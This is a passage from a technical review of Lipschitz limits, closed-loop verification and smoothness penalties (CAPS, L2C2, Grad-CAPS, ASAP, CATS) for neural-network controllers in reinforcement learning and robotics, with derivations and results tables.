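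Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verification program combines linear relaxation with repeated splitting. If the bound for a box of inputs is too loose to settle the question, the program splits it into smaller boxes, where the relaxation's straight lines fit more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting every input range in half produces 8 boxes for three inputs and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

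The same program can bound the action itself over all observations within a sensor's error range, and an engineer may find that bound more useful than a Lipschitz constant.

### Verifying the whole control loop

A low Lipschitz bound on the network doesn't make the control loop stable. For the earlier plant x′ = 1.2x + u with the controller u = −k · x, x² grows by 21% at every step when k is 0.1, but falls to 4% of its previous value when k is 1.

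In this example, x² serves as a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step, the state approaches the target. For a neural controller π and a plant f, the verifier has to show that

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)

for every state x in a region, apart from a small tolerance around the target. alpha-beta-CROWN treats the plant, the controller and V as one combined function and bounds it box by box, so the plant can be nonlinear. It reports that the condition is verified, false or still undecided. The state could also leave the region before V has fallen far, so the guarantee covers only starting states where V is below its smallest value on the region's edge.

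Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train the controller and the Lyapunov function together and then verify them. Their condition allows for disturbances up to a known size and guarantees that the state eventually stays within some distance of the target. Both networks have built-in Lipschitz limits, which they use to derive bounds on the second and third derivatives. These bounds speed up verification. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including an inverted pendulum, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane and a SCARA robot arm.

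Another approach compares two runs of the loop that start from different states. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, prove that within one control step the distance between the runs grows by at most a factor of

(L_u · L_n · t + 1) · e^(L_x · t),

where t is the elapsed time, L_n is the network's Lipschitz constant, and L_u and L_x are the plant's constants for the action and the state. Lowering L_n to zero still leaves the exponential term. For an upright pendulum with gravity 10 and mass and length both 1, L_x is about 15 per second, and this term alone reaches 3.3 million after one second. Their tool, DeepNNC, divides the range of starting states into parts and estimates a separate constant for each.

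Wang and colleagues calculate how strongly a disturbance affects the loop. Their *gain bound* is an upper limit on the ratio of the difference in the system's output to the difference in the disturbance, both measured over a whole run. They compare three approaches. The first puts the plant and every neuron into one large semidefinite program. The second replaces the network with its Lipschitz bound. Their own method keeps more of the interaction between plant and network, but the size of its main conditions doesn't depend on the number of layers. The table gives the best bound from each approach (lower is better).

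| System | Network | Full program | Lipschitz bound only | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state variable | 60 layers of 50 neurons | 6.41 | 7.14 | 6.46 |
| One state variable | 5,000 layers of 50 | out of memory | 7.61 | 6.92 |
| Five state variables | 60 layers of 50 | 7.68 | 9.20 | 7.75 |
| Five state variables | 5,000 layers of 50 | out of memory | 10.29 | 7.72 |
| Spacecraft docking, four state variables | two layers of 256, then two outputs | 1.15 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

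In the docking example, a conventional linear controller steers the spacecraft, the network adds a correction, and the thrust may differ from the command by up to 5%. Replacing the network with its Lipschitz bound gives a result 56% worse than the full program's, because the bound is a single number that doesn't indicate whether the network pushes the state towards the target or away from it.

The largest networks here have 250,000 neurons, but all the plants are linear and have at most five state variables. The first four rows also use invented systems. The result is good evidence that network depth is no longer the main obstacle for linear plants, but it doesn't cover a walking robot, whose dynamics change abruptly when a foot touches the ground.

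### Designs that limit the constant

*Spectral normalisation* divides each weight matrix by its operator norm, so that every layer has norm 1. Multiplying by a chosen number K then gives a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most K. This limit holds throughout training, provided the program computes the norms accurately. But the guarantee uses the product bound, so it rules out many functions that respect the limit. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. With a limit of 1, the steepest multiple of |x| that a spectrally normalised network with one hidden layer can produce is |x|/2.

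*Orthogonal layers* keep all the singular values of each weight matrix at 1, so that no direction shrinks unnecessarily. The Cayley transform turns any square matrix of trainable numbers into an orthogonal one, so the network can be trained as usual. The Lipschitz limit is guaranteed here too, and the network's actual sensitivity tends to be closer to it.

*Sandwich layers* guarantee the limit without relying on the product bound. Each layer computes

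g(x) = √2 · Aᵀ D σ(√2 · D⁻¹ B x + b), with A Aᵀ + B Bᵀ = I,

where σ is the activation function and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The same slope inequality that LipSDP uses shows why this layer never increases distances. Let p be D times the change in the activations. Multiplying each neuron's inequality by the square of its entry in D and adding them up gives

‖p‖² ≤ √2 · (Bᵀp) · δx.

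The squared change in the output is 2‖Aᵀp‖², which equals 2‖p‖² − 2‖Bᵀp‖². Substituting the inequality gives

‖δg‖² ≤ 2√2 · (Bᵀp) · δx − 2‖Bᵀp‖² = ‖δx‖² − ‖δx − √2 · Bᵀp‖² ≤ ‖δx‖².

To set a limit of K, the network multiplies its input and its output by √K. Individual weight matrices can have norms above 1, and a single Sandwich layer can reproduce |x| exactly with a limit of 1. (Take A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2, B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, D = I and b = 0.)

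*LipsNet*, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts the output while the controller is running. It starts with an ordinary network f and computes

π(s) = K · f(s) / (‖J_f(s)‖ + c),

where J_f is the Jacobian of f, c is a small positive number and K is a limit that training can adjust. For a ReLU network and a fixed K, this keeps the slope below K wherever no neuron switches. But the Jacobian can jump when a neuron does switch, and the output then jumps with it. Suppose f has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 3 beyond it, with f(1) = 1. With K = 1 and a negligible c, the output falls from 1 to 1/3 as x passes 1. The formula therefore guarantees a limit on the slope within each linear piece, but not across their boundaries. It also requires a Jacobian at every control step.

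*LipsNet++* treats sensor noise and the policy's own sensitivity as separate problems. Its first layer converts the observations into frequencies with a Fourier transform and multiplies them by a matrix trained to keep useful frequencies and suppress noise. The controller that follows is an ordinary network trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The penalty encourages a low Lipschitz constant but doesn't guarantee one, because it acts only on states that occur in training and the network may still be steep elsewhere. A frequency filter also does little against a constant sensor error, which looks the same as a real, lasting change in the state. Song and colleagues report that LipsNet++ achieved the best noise robustness and action smoothness in both simulated and real-world experiments.

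### Pendulum swing-up and Pong

In 2024 Barbara and colleagues tested whether built-in limits make policies more robust. On the pendulum, whose motor could deliver at most 1 newton-metre, they compared ordinary networks with Sandwich networks that had a similar number of trainable parameters. They trained ten policies for each setting with PPO and tested every policy from 1,024 random starting states.

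Without disturbances, the network with a Lipschitz limit of 4 performed almost as well as the ordinary network, with a final return of −157 compared with −153. The researchers then added either a delay of 0.1 seconds or false observations. They used gradient descent on four successive windows of 50 time steps to find the most harmful false observations, allowing a shift of up to 0.11 in the observation. In the runs they plotted, only the limited policy held the rod upright under each disturbance.

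The limit explains much of this result. A shift of 0.11 can change the limited policy's torque by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 newton-metres, while the ordinary policy could switch from full torque one way to full torque the other. A delay acts like a false observation, because the policy responds to where the rod was 0.1 seconds earlier. Performance under both disturbances improved steadily as the limit fell, but at a limit of 3 the policies no longer controlled the pendulum well even without disturbances. The best swing-up policy switches abruptly, and a network with such a low limit can't approximate those switches closely enough.

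In the video game Pong, the policy receives greyscale images and moves a paddle. Scores range from −21 to 21. Barbara and colleagues trained four policies for each design and limit and played 20 games with each. The attacks searched for the small image change that altered the network's output most. The table shows part of the results. Its last column gives the average size of the smallest attack that made the policy lose, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

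| Design | Limit | Highest sensitivity found | Score without attack | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | not tested |
| Orthogonal | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Orthogonal | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 54.0 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

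Networks with spectral normalisation and a limit of 10 used barely a quarter of the permitted sensitivity and lost almost every point. Sandwich networks with the same limit played nearly as well as the ordinary network and withstood attacks more than ten times as large. They also did better than orthogonal networks, although the orthogonal networks came closer to the limit. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent.

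Low sensitivity alone did not make a policy hard to beat. The three designs with a limit of 100 had nearly the same measured sensitivity, but the network with spectral normalisation lost to attacks half as large as those the other two withstood. It was also barely more robust than the ordinary network, whose sensitivity was 17 times higher. Its weaker play probably contributed, since a smaller disruption is enough to make a policy lose if it normally wins by less.

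The actions in Pong are discrete, so the limit applies to the numbers from which the policy chooses a movement, not to the movement itself. The chosen movement can therefore still differ between two almost identical images. Each setting had only four training runs, so small differences between designs are uncertain. The weaker results at a limit of 5 may partly reflect unfinished training.

### Copying an expert under sensor noise

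Wu and colleagues used a different kind of limit to train policies from recorded demonstrations. They measure each weight matrix by its largest absolute row sum, which bounds how much the largest input change can grow. Each layer rescales its matrix to a trainable size cᵢ (after a function that keeps the size positive), so the product of these sizes is always a valid upper bound on the network's constant. The training loss then includes the term

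0.001 · max(c₁ · c₂ · … · c_M − K, 0),

which penalises the product only while it exceeds the target K. The target itself is therefore only encouraged, but anyone can read the bound that training actually reached from the finished network. Wu and colleagues call their design LipsNet, although it doesn't use the gradient normalisation of the earlier LipsNet.

They recorded 100 runs of an expert policy on each of four simulated tasks and trained four copies with each method. One of the methods, by Shen and colleagues, searches for the worst neighbouring state during training. The tests used random noise and two kinds of trained attacker, one that tried to change the action as much as possible and one that tried to lower future rewards. The table shows the mean return without noise and under the most harmful of the three kinds of noise. The noise was at most 0.03 for the three walking and hopping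 robots and 0.10 for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole.

| Task and target K | Ordinary, no noise | Limited, no noise | Ordinary, worst | Limited, worst | Shen and colleagues' method, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 | 873 |
| Walker, 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 | 1,379 |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 | 2,430 |
| CartPole, 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 | 177 |

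The limit reduced the return without noise by at most about 2% and improved the worst case on every task, from 11% on CartPole to 63% on Walker. Even with the limit, the return on Hopper fell by two thirds. Individual runs varied widely, with standard deviations on Walker of 1,689 for the limited policies and 1,551 for the ordinary ones. Each mean covers 300 runs, but these came from only a few trained policies and attackers, so they are far from independent.

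The theorem in the same paper does not guarantee these results, because it does not cover deterministic policies in a deterministic physics simulator. It does apply to the CartPole policy, which is stochastic. But with K = 10 and noise of 0.10, the theorem's upper bound on the total variation between the action distributions is at least 1. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound does not restrict the policy.

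### A limit on one part of a drone controller

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, put a Lipschitz limit on a network that handles only part of the control task. A landing drone pushes air against the ground, which creates extra upward force. The drone's controller includes an *observer*, a conventional algorithm that compares expected with measured motion and attributes the difference to a disturbance. The observer needs time to react, so a neural network predicts the disturbance in advance from the drone's height, speed, thrust and tilt. The observer then estimates only the network's error, and the controller cancels the sum of the two estimates.

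The researchers used spectral normalisation to give the network a fixed Lipschitz limit and trained it on ordinary landings over flat ground. They tested four limits on the real drone, first over flat ground and then with a sloping surface near the landing spot, which changed the airflow. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the error in height after the drone had settled.

| Limit | Flat ground | Near a slope |
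|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 cm | 1.69 ± 2.01 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 cm | 0.63 ± 0.12 cm |
| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 cm | 1.53 ± 2.07 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 cm | 2.59 ± 2.49 cm |

Over flat ground, the network's training data matched the test, and a limit of 1.0 let it follow the ground effect more accurately than a limit of 0.5. Near the slope, the same position and speed came with a different force, so predictions that were accurate over flat ground were wrong there. A higher limit also lets the wrong prediction change faster as the drone moves. If the limit is L and the network's inputs change at a rate r, its prediction changes at a rate of at most L · r. The observer must track this changing error, which is easier when L is small. Zhang, Suganda and colleagues say the results at 2.0 were poor because a high limit makes the network more sensitive to noise and to mistakes outside its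 training data.

The same mechanism appears in the stability proof. The drone's motion changes the network's prediction, and an error in that prediction changes the motion, which creates a second feedback loop. The strength of this loop is proportional to L, so a smaller L lets the ordinary controller and observer stay stable with more moderate settings.

The advantage of 1.0 over 0.5 on flat ground is clear, because the two means are about three standard deviations apart. The evidence for the reversal near the slope is weaker. The main comparisons used only five landings per method, so with a standard deviation of 2.07 cm, the mean of 1.53 cm is very uncertain. Without a network, the observer had an error of 0.66 ± 0.10 cm near the slope, practically the same as the best network. Underfitting also doesn't fully explain the result for the lowest limit. If the network hardly responded, the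 error near the slope should have been close to that of the observer alone, but it was 1.69 cm, more than twice as large.

The limit values don't transfer directly to other machines, because the researchers divided each input and the predicted disturbance by its standard deviation in the training data. A limit of 1.0 means that changing the input by one standard deviation can change the output by at most one standard deviation. The limit applies only to the learned prediction. The conventional part of the controller has its own sensitivity, which stayed the same throughout the sweep.

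When conditions change permanently, retraining may help more than a lower limit. In a separate test with fast figure-of-eight flights close to the ground, the original network with a limit had a height error of 4.09 cm, compared with 1.91 cm for the observer alone. Retraining the network on 30 seconds of data from such flights reduced its error to 0.89 cm.

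## Simulation experiments with smoothness penalties

A smoothness penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows when the policy's actions differ between similar states. It works with ordinary networks and adds no computation once the controller is running, but it does not guarantee a Lipschitz limit. Researchers have proposed several of these penalties since 2020, and they disagree about whether a penalty should cover nearby states in every direction or only successive states in a run.

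### Why training leaves policies unsmooth

Rewards that ignore changes of action and random noise in training can make a policy unsmooth, and so can estimation error. Many algorithms adjust the policy towards the actions that a second network, the value estimate, rates highest. Kobayashi and Yamanaka point out that errors in this estimate tend to produce extreme actions. On the pendulum, where full torque barely reduces the reward, a small error can make full torque look best in one state and zero torque in the next. An ordinary neural network can learn that jump, and Kobayashi notes that the risk is greater with little data. In their one-dimensional tracking task, Mysore and colleagues saw that policies that began to oscillate early in training seemed unable to stop.

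Christmann and colleagues warn that subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes is hard to tune, because a large penalty can teach the policy to do almost nothing and a small one may have no effect. Ahn and colleagues cite reports that such penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. A reward penalty also affects the policy only through the value estimate, which may be wrong. A penalty in the loss acts on the policy directly, because the training program can calculate exactly how each network weight affects the difference between two actions.

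### The CAPS loss

CAPS, the method of Mysore and colleagues, subtracts two penalties from the objective J that the training algorithm normally maximises:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T · L_T − λ_S · L_S

L_T = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖, where s̄ₜ is sₜ plus Gaussian noise of width σ.

The temporal term L_T compares the actions in two successive states, and the spatial term L_S compares the action in a state with the action in a random neighbouring state. The coefficients λ_T and λ_S set the strength of these terms. Later methods mostly square the differences, which puts more weight on large jumps.

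One update works like this:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions, each with a state and its successor.
2. Compute J as usual.
3. Add noise to each state to create a neighbour.
4. Run the policy on the state, the successor and the neighbour.
5. Average both penalties over the batch, subtract them from J, and adjust the weights in the direction that raises the result.

For example, a pendulum policy might set the torque to −gθ, with g currently at 10. The recorded angle is 0.10 radians, the next angle is 0.08 and the random neighbour is 0.16. The torques are −1.0, −0.8 and −1.6, so L_T is 0.2 and L_S is 0.6. With λ_T = 0.1 and λ_S = 0.5, the total penalty is 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32. Both differences are proportional to g, so each unit of g adds 0.032 to the penalty. If J would rise by 0.05 per unit of g, the update still increases g, but by less than it would without the penalty. If J would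 rise by only 0.02, the update decreases g, which makes the policy gentler. The spatial term makes up 15/16 of the penalty here because its coefficient is five times as large and the random neighbour is three times as far away as the next state.

Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four training algorithms on four simulated tasks. For each of the 16 combinations, they chose the coefficients separately and trained 11 controllers. The mean smoothness score (lower is smoother) improved in every combination, by 87% for the pendulum with the algorithm TD3 but only 6% for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with SAC. The mean return fell in nine combinations and rose in seven, including all four on Ant.

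### L2C2 and the loss of expressiveness

Kobayashi objected to the temporal term in CAPS as well as its unbounded Gaussian neighbours. The temporal term links every action in a run to the next, so in the extreme case training ends with one constant action. L2C2 uses only neighbours from its box around the current state and weakens the penalty for those farther away. In his experiments, the coefficient is 1.0 for a neighbour at the state itself, 0.02 halfway to the edge of the box and 0.01 at the edge. L2C2 also penalises differences in the value estimate.

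Each method was used to train 18 controllers on four tasks with noisy observations. CAPS failed on all four tasks. Controllers trained with it had a return of 911 on Ant, compared with 2,724 without a penalty and 2,763 with L2C2, and their actions barely changed from step to step. L2C2 preserved the return but smoothed the actions much less. It reduced the average action change by 16% on Ant and 27% on Reacher, a simulated arm, but increased it on Hopper.

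CAPS probably failed more because of its settings than because of the method itself. Kobayashi took its coefficients from the published code and did not tune them. Christmann and colleagues later used the same coefficients for three simulated walking and balancing tasks, where they barely affected the return or the smoothness score. A coefficient's effect depends on its size relative to J, which varies with the task's rewards and the training algorithm.

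### Grad-CAPS and zigzags

CAPS gives the same temporal penalty to the action sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 as to 0, 1, 2, 3, because every step changes the action by 1. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to penalise only the zigzag. Their method, Grad-CAPS, compares successive changes:

‖(aₜ₊₁ − aₜ) − (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)‖.

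This value is 2 at every step of the zigzag and 0 for the steady climb. They dropped the spatial term because the temporal term had mattered more for smooth actions in the CAPS experiments.

Training can still lower this penalty by shrinking every change, which brings back the over-smoothing. Lee and colleagues therefore divide by the net displacement, aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁, so that halving all the actions no longer lowers the penalty. To keep the result finite when the displacement is near zero, they pass 1/displacement through a tanh, which limits it to 1. But the tanh removes much of the benefit for typical robot commands. If a motor's command lies between −1 and 1, the displacement is at most 2 and the multiplier stays between 0.46 and 1, so shrinking the actions still lowers the penalty.

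On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot trained with SAC, CAPS cut the average action change by 39% but lowered the return from 13,060 to 10,126. Grad-CAPS cut the action change by 10% and kept the return at 13,092. On Humanoid, the action change fell by 34% and the return rose from 7,530 without a penalty to 8,014. These tests probably understate the effect of Grad-CAPS, because the average action change, like the CAPS penalty, does not distinguish actions that zigzag from actions that climb steadily.

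### The 2024 benchmark

Christmann and colleagues compared the penalties CAPS and L2C2 with three network designs and two hybrids that each combined LipsNet with one of the penalties. They used PPO on four standard tasks, three tasks for a four-legged robot, and one in which a robot hand turns a cube, with nine training runs each.

They recommended L2C2 and especially the LipsNet–L2C2 hybrid. The hybrid improved the smoothness score by 26.8% on average, and they reported a worst loss of return of 2.8%. Both figures exclude Ant and LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, because results there varied so much between methods. Over the six remaining tasks, their published scores give an average improvement of only about 5% for CAPS or L2C2 alone. On LunarLander, the two hybrids had returns of −281 and −304, compared with 170 without a penalty. The researchers suspect that the hybrids learned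 to be smooth before they learned to land, and suggest that a better schedule for the penalty's strength might help.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It used short training runs on its standard tasks, and the unpenalised pendulum controllers reached a return of −944, where a good controller gets about −150. The smoothness of controllers that can't yet do the task reveals little about the smoothness of fully trained ones. CAPS also failed on LunarLander in this benchmark, with a return of −117, but reached 187 and 206 with PPO in two later studies.

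### ASAP and predicted actions

Kwak and Hwang published ASAP in January 2026. It tries to bring each action close to the average action over all the states that could have followed the same previous state. A second output p of the policy network estimates this average by predicting the next action from the current state. Two losses connect the outputs:

- ‖π(sₜ) − p(sₜ₋₁)‖², which adjusts only the action
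- ‖p(sₜ₋₁) − π(sₜ)‖², which adjusts only the prediction

The two expressions have the same value, but separating them lets the designer set a different strength for each. If the policy alternates between torques of 1.0 and 1.4 in the states that can follow sₜ₋₁, the best prediction is 1.2, and the first loss pulls both torques towards it. The prediction always lags behind a policy that is still changing, which can slow learning. ASAP's full loss also includes a temporal penalty based on Grad-CAPS.

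Across six tasks, ASAP improved the smoothness score, where lower is smoother, by an average of 43.3% with PPO and 27.9% with SAC. With PPO on Walker, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.345 while the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128. On Hopper, the score fell by 89.5%, but the return also fell, from 2,902 to 2,691. In a more realistic simulator, ASAP cut a robot arm's average positioning error from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. On a cube-lifting task, the score improved by 60%, but the standard deviation of the return doubled. Kwak and Hwang think the penalty stopped some runs from exploring enough to learn.

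### The June 2026 redesign of L2C2

L2C2 turned out to smooth very little. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found three faults in it and corrected them in a new version, L2C2-v2.

With many inputs, almost all of L2C2's neighbours lie near the edge of the box and so get the minimum penalty coefficient. L2C2-v2 raises the distance to a power of about 0.9 times the number of inputs. This spreads the distances almost evenly between 0 and 1, however many inputs there are, so more neighbours get a strong penalty.

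L2C2 measures the difference between two action distributions with the squared Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.1 and means 0.6 apart, the distance is already 0.989. Moving the means slightly closer barely lowers it, so the penalty does little to correct the largest jumps. L2C2-v2 instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.

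*Averaging.* To give the worst states in a batch more weight than a plain average does, L2C2-v2 uses

T · ln Σ exp(ℓᵢ / T),

where ℓᵢ is the penalty for the i-th state and T is the average penalty in the batch. If four states have penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 5, T is 2 and the worst state receives 71% of the weight instead of 25%.

In tests on three tasks with two training algorithms and 20 runs each, the redesigned penalty gave smoother actions than training without a penalty in all six combinations and a higher return in five. Adding any single correction to the old penalty made no significant difference, but removing one from the new penalty made the results clearly worse. The change to the distance mattered least. On Ant, where the goal is to move as fast as possible, stronger smoothing steadily lowered the return.

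Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute L2C2's good results in earlier studies to its smoothing of the value estimate. Kobayashi's 2022 experiments don't support this explanation well, because removing the value-smoothing part of the penalty hardly changed the results. But those experiments also used other techniques to stabilise the value estimate, which may have hidden the effect of the smoothing.

### CATS

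In October 2026, Ahn and colleagues proposed a much simpler method. CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness) keeps only the temporal term of CAPS, squares it, and increases its coefficient during training. Its loss, which training minimises, is

L = L_RL + (k/K) · λ · L_T, with L_T = E ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖².

L_RL is the algorithm's usual loss, μ is the policy's mean action, and s and s′ are successive states. The number of steps taken so far is k, and the total planned is K. The coefficient therefore starts at zero and rises linearly to λ, so the policy can first learn to do the task and then learn to do it smoothly.

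The argument for leaving out the spatial term is that it restricts the controller too much. A controller can often repeat its action for one more step with little loss of performance, because the next state follows from the current one. But a state the same distance away in another direction may need a different action.

A temporal term alone could still leave the policy very sensitive to noise in those other directions. Ahn and colleagues answer this concern with a proposition about states that lead to the same next state. Let u and v be two independent draws from the states that can precede s′, weighted by how often each does so in training, and let

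L_S = E over s′ [ E over u, v ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² ].

The proposition is that L_S ≤ 2 · L_T. This L_S measures an effect of training and is not a term in the loss. The idea is that if the actions in u and v are each close to the action in s′, they must be close to each other.

The proof fixes s′ and writes m for the average of μ(u) over its possible predecessors. It then uses two standard facts about averages:

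- The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, so E ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² = 2 · E ‖μ(u) − m‖².
- The mean squared distance from any fixed point is the variance plus the squared distance from the mean, so E ‖μ(u) − μ(s′)‖² = E ‖μ(u) − m‖² + ‖m − μ(s′)‖².

Combining them and averaging over s′ gives

L_T = ½ · L_S + E ‖m − μ(s′)‖².

The last term can't be negative, so L_S is at most 2 · L_T. For example, suppose s′ has two equally likely predecessors with actions 0.2 and 0.6, and its own action is 0.5. Then L_T is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. The two draws differ half the time, so L_S is 0.16/2 = 0.08, which is below the limit of 2 · L_T = 0.10.

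The proof needs no assumption about the plant or the network beyond finite averages, but the result is also limited. It concerns an average, so rare large jumps can remain. It also covers only states that share a successor, and these need not include all of a state's neighbours. In the pendulum simulator, the next angle equals the current angle plus 0.05 times the next velocity. Two states with the same successor must therefore have the same angle, and can differ only in velocity, by up to 0.6 radians per second. The proposition limits how much the torque changes with velocity but does not directly limit how much it changes with angle. (States whose paths meet two or more steps later can have different angles, but the limit on their actions is weaker.)

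Ahn and colleagues link shared successors to spatial smoothness by assuming that nearby states often have overlapping sets of possible next states, which they present as a hypothesis to test. Their nearest-neighbour measurements confirmed that CATS brings actions closer together when the next states are similar, but the hypothesis needs a test with sensor noise.

### Results without sensor noise

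Ahn and colleagues used five tasks: Ant, Hopper, Walker, LunarLander and the pendulum. They trained ten controllers per method with both PPO and SAC, which makes ten settings in all. CATS improved the smoothness score by 63.2% on average, from 7% for LunarLander with PPO to 91.3% for Ant with PPO. Their published scores and returns also give the figures for the other methods:

| Method | Average change in smoothness score | Settings with a lower mean return than no penalty |
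|---|---|---|
| CAPS | −26% | 5 of 10 |
| L2C2 (original) | +3% | 6 of 10 |
| Grad-CAPS | −28% | 4 of 10 |
| ASAP | −38% | 4 of 10 |
| LipsNet++ | −29% | 6 of 10 |
| CATS | −63% | 0 of 10 |

CATS had the best score in every setting except LunarLander with PPO, where LipsNet++ was smoother but lost 39% of the return.

Some of this lead may come from tuning. The researchers tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves, with the same budget for each, and chose the smoothest setting whose return stayed within the range of the unpenalised controllers. For CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP, they used settings that Kwak and Hwang had collected for the ASAP study. Those settings had not been chosen by the same rule, and a stronger coefficient might have made some of these methods smoother without much loss of return. Kwak and Hwang are also two of the four CATS researchers, so they are unlikely to have set up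 ASAP, at least, carelessly. The comparison does not include L2C2-v2.

The last column also exaggerates some differences. On Ant with SAC, Grad-CAPS counts as a loss because its return was 3,609 instead of 3,656, even though the confidence intervals extend several hundred points either way. There is strong evidence that CATS smooths much more than these baselines as configured. The evidence that it also improves the return is weaker, although the gain on Ant with PPO, from 1,411 to 2,973, is clear.

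The gradual increase in the coefficient accounts for part of the result. Ahn and colleagues also trained controllers on Ant, Hopper and Walker with a constant coefficient, either λ or λ/2, and CATS had a higher return than both in five of six settings. The gap was largest on Ant with SAC, where CATS reached a return of 4,251, compared with 3,656 without a penalty and 2,572 and 3,129 with the constant coefficients. In that setting, however, a constant λ gave a much better smoothness score than CATS (0.290 compared with 0.557). CATS lengthened training time by 19.8%, the smallest increase among the methods tested; the largest was 83.5%.

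### Hopper and Walker with sensor noise

The noise tests used the trained Hopper and Walker controllers. Each sensor reading received a random error of up to σ times its usual spread, with σ rising from 0 to 0.5. Controllers trained with CATS had a higher return and a better smoothness score than the unpenalised controllers at every noise level. With PPO on Hopper, for example, the return at σ = 0.5 was 1,743 with CATS and 1,343 without a penalty.

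Compared with CAPS, which has a spatial term, the results are less one-sided. The table shows smoothness scores without noise and at the highest noise level:

| Robot and algorithm | No penalty | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 1.16 → 1.94 | 0.47 → 1.01 | 0.22 → 0.63 |
| Hopper, SAC | 1.51 → 2.50 | 1.24 → 1.88 | 0.26 → 1.43 |
| Walker, PPO | 1.68 → 2.31 | 0.51 → 0.96 | 0.41 → 1.12 |
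| Walker, SAC | 1.27 → 2.59 | 1.18 → 2.26 | 0.42 → 1.71 |

CATS stayed smoother than CAPS in three of the four settings, but its score rose by a larger factor in all four. On Walker with PPO, CAPS was smoother from σ = 0.3 upwards. The confidence intervals overlap there, but the pattern is what one would expect if CATS reduces the policy's response to real motion more than its response to noise. The return did not follow this pattern, since CATS and CAPS were nearly equal on Walker with PPO at the highest noise level (2,427 and 2,398).

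### Returns at matched smoothness

When one method gives smoother actions and another a higher return, it is unclear which balances the two better. Ahn and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of three methods to reach similar smoothness scores, then compared their returns. The methods were CAPS with only its temporal term, CAPS with only its spatial term, and LipsNet++, which penalises the Jacobian directly. The target scores were 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and each controller had to come within 10% of its target. The tests again used Hopper and Walker with PPO and SAC.

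With moderate smoothing, all three methods had similar returns. As the smoothing became stronger, the controllers with only the temporal term kept substantially more of their return than the others did. This is better evidence for temporal penalties than the main comparison is, because it depends less on how well each method's smoothing strength was chosen.

The test favours the temporal term in one respect, because in noise-free runs the smoothness score reflects only the changes that a temporal penalty lowers. A spatial penalty reaches the same score by making the policy less sensitive in every direction, so its controllers may tolerate noise better. Comparing the methods at an equal response to random sensor errors would show whether the temporal term still keeps more return. The experiment also leaves out penalties that combine a temporal and a spatial term, which most earlier methods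 use.

### Is a spatial penalty necessary?

Mysore and colleagues included both terms in CAPS because they expected the temporal term to be enough only where the simulator describes the machine well. Christmann and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the temporal term might be redundant, since a random neighbour and the next state should give roughly the same training signal. The signals would match only if a policy were about equally sensitive to state changes in all directions, and the results at matched smoothness suggest that the two terms have different drawbacks.

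Experiments by Kwak and Hwang support an explicit spatial term. They trained PPO controllers with a temporal penalty alone and then added ASAP's spatial term:

| Temporal penalty | Robot | Score, temporal only | Score, spatial term added | Return, temporal only | Return, spatial term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | Hopper | 0.371 | 0.235 | 2,962 | 2,973 |
| CAPS | Walker | 0.872 | 0.389 | 2,249 | 2,357 |
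| Grad-CAPS | Hopper | 0.241 | 0.179 | 2,963 | 2,691 |
| Grad-CAPS | Walker | 0.541 | 0.345 | 2,659 | 3,128 |

The spatial term improved the score every time, by 26% to 55%, and lowered the return only once. But the temporal coefficient stayed the same, so adding the spatial term also increased the total smoothing. A stronger temporal penalty might have improved the score as much. In the later study by Ahn and colleagues, a strong temporal penalty alone gave better scores than ASAP on both robots, even with a constant coefficient. The spatial term helps when the temporal penalty is weak, but these experiments don't show that it is necessary.

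As a direct test, Ahn and colleagues measured how far random sensor errors move the action for CATS and the other methods. In nine of the ten settings, CATS was about as insensitive to these errors as several methods with explicit spatial penalties. On Hopper it matched LipsNet++, which had a much lower return. For most of the tasks, these results support the hypothesis about overlapping next states.

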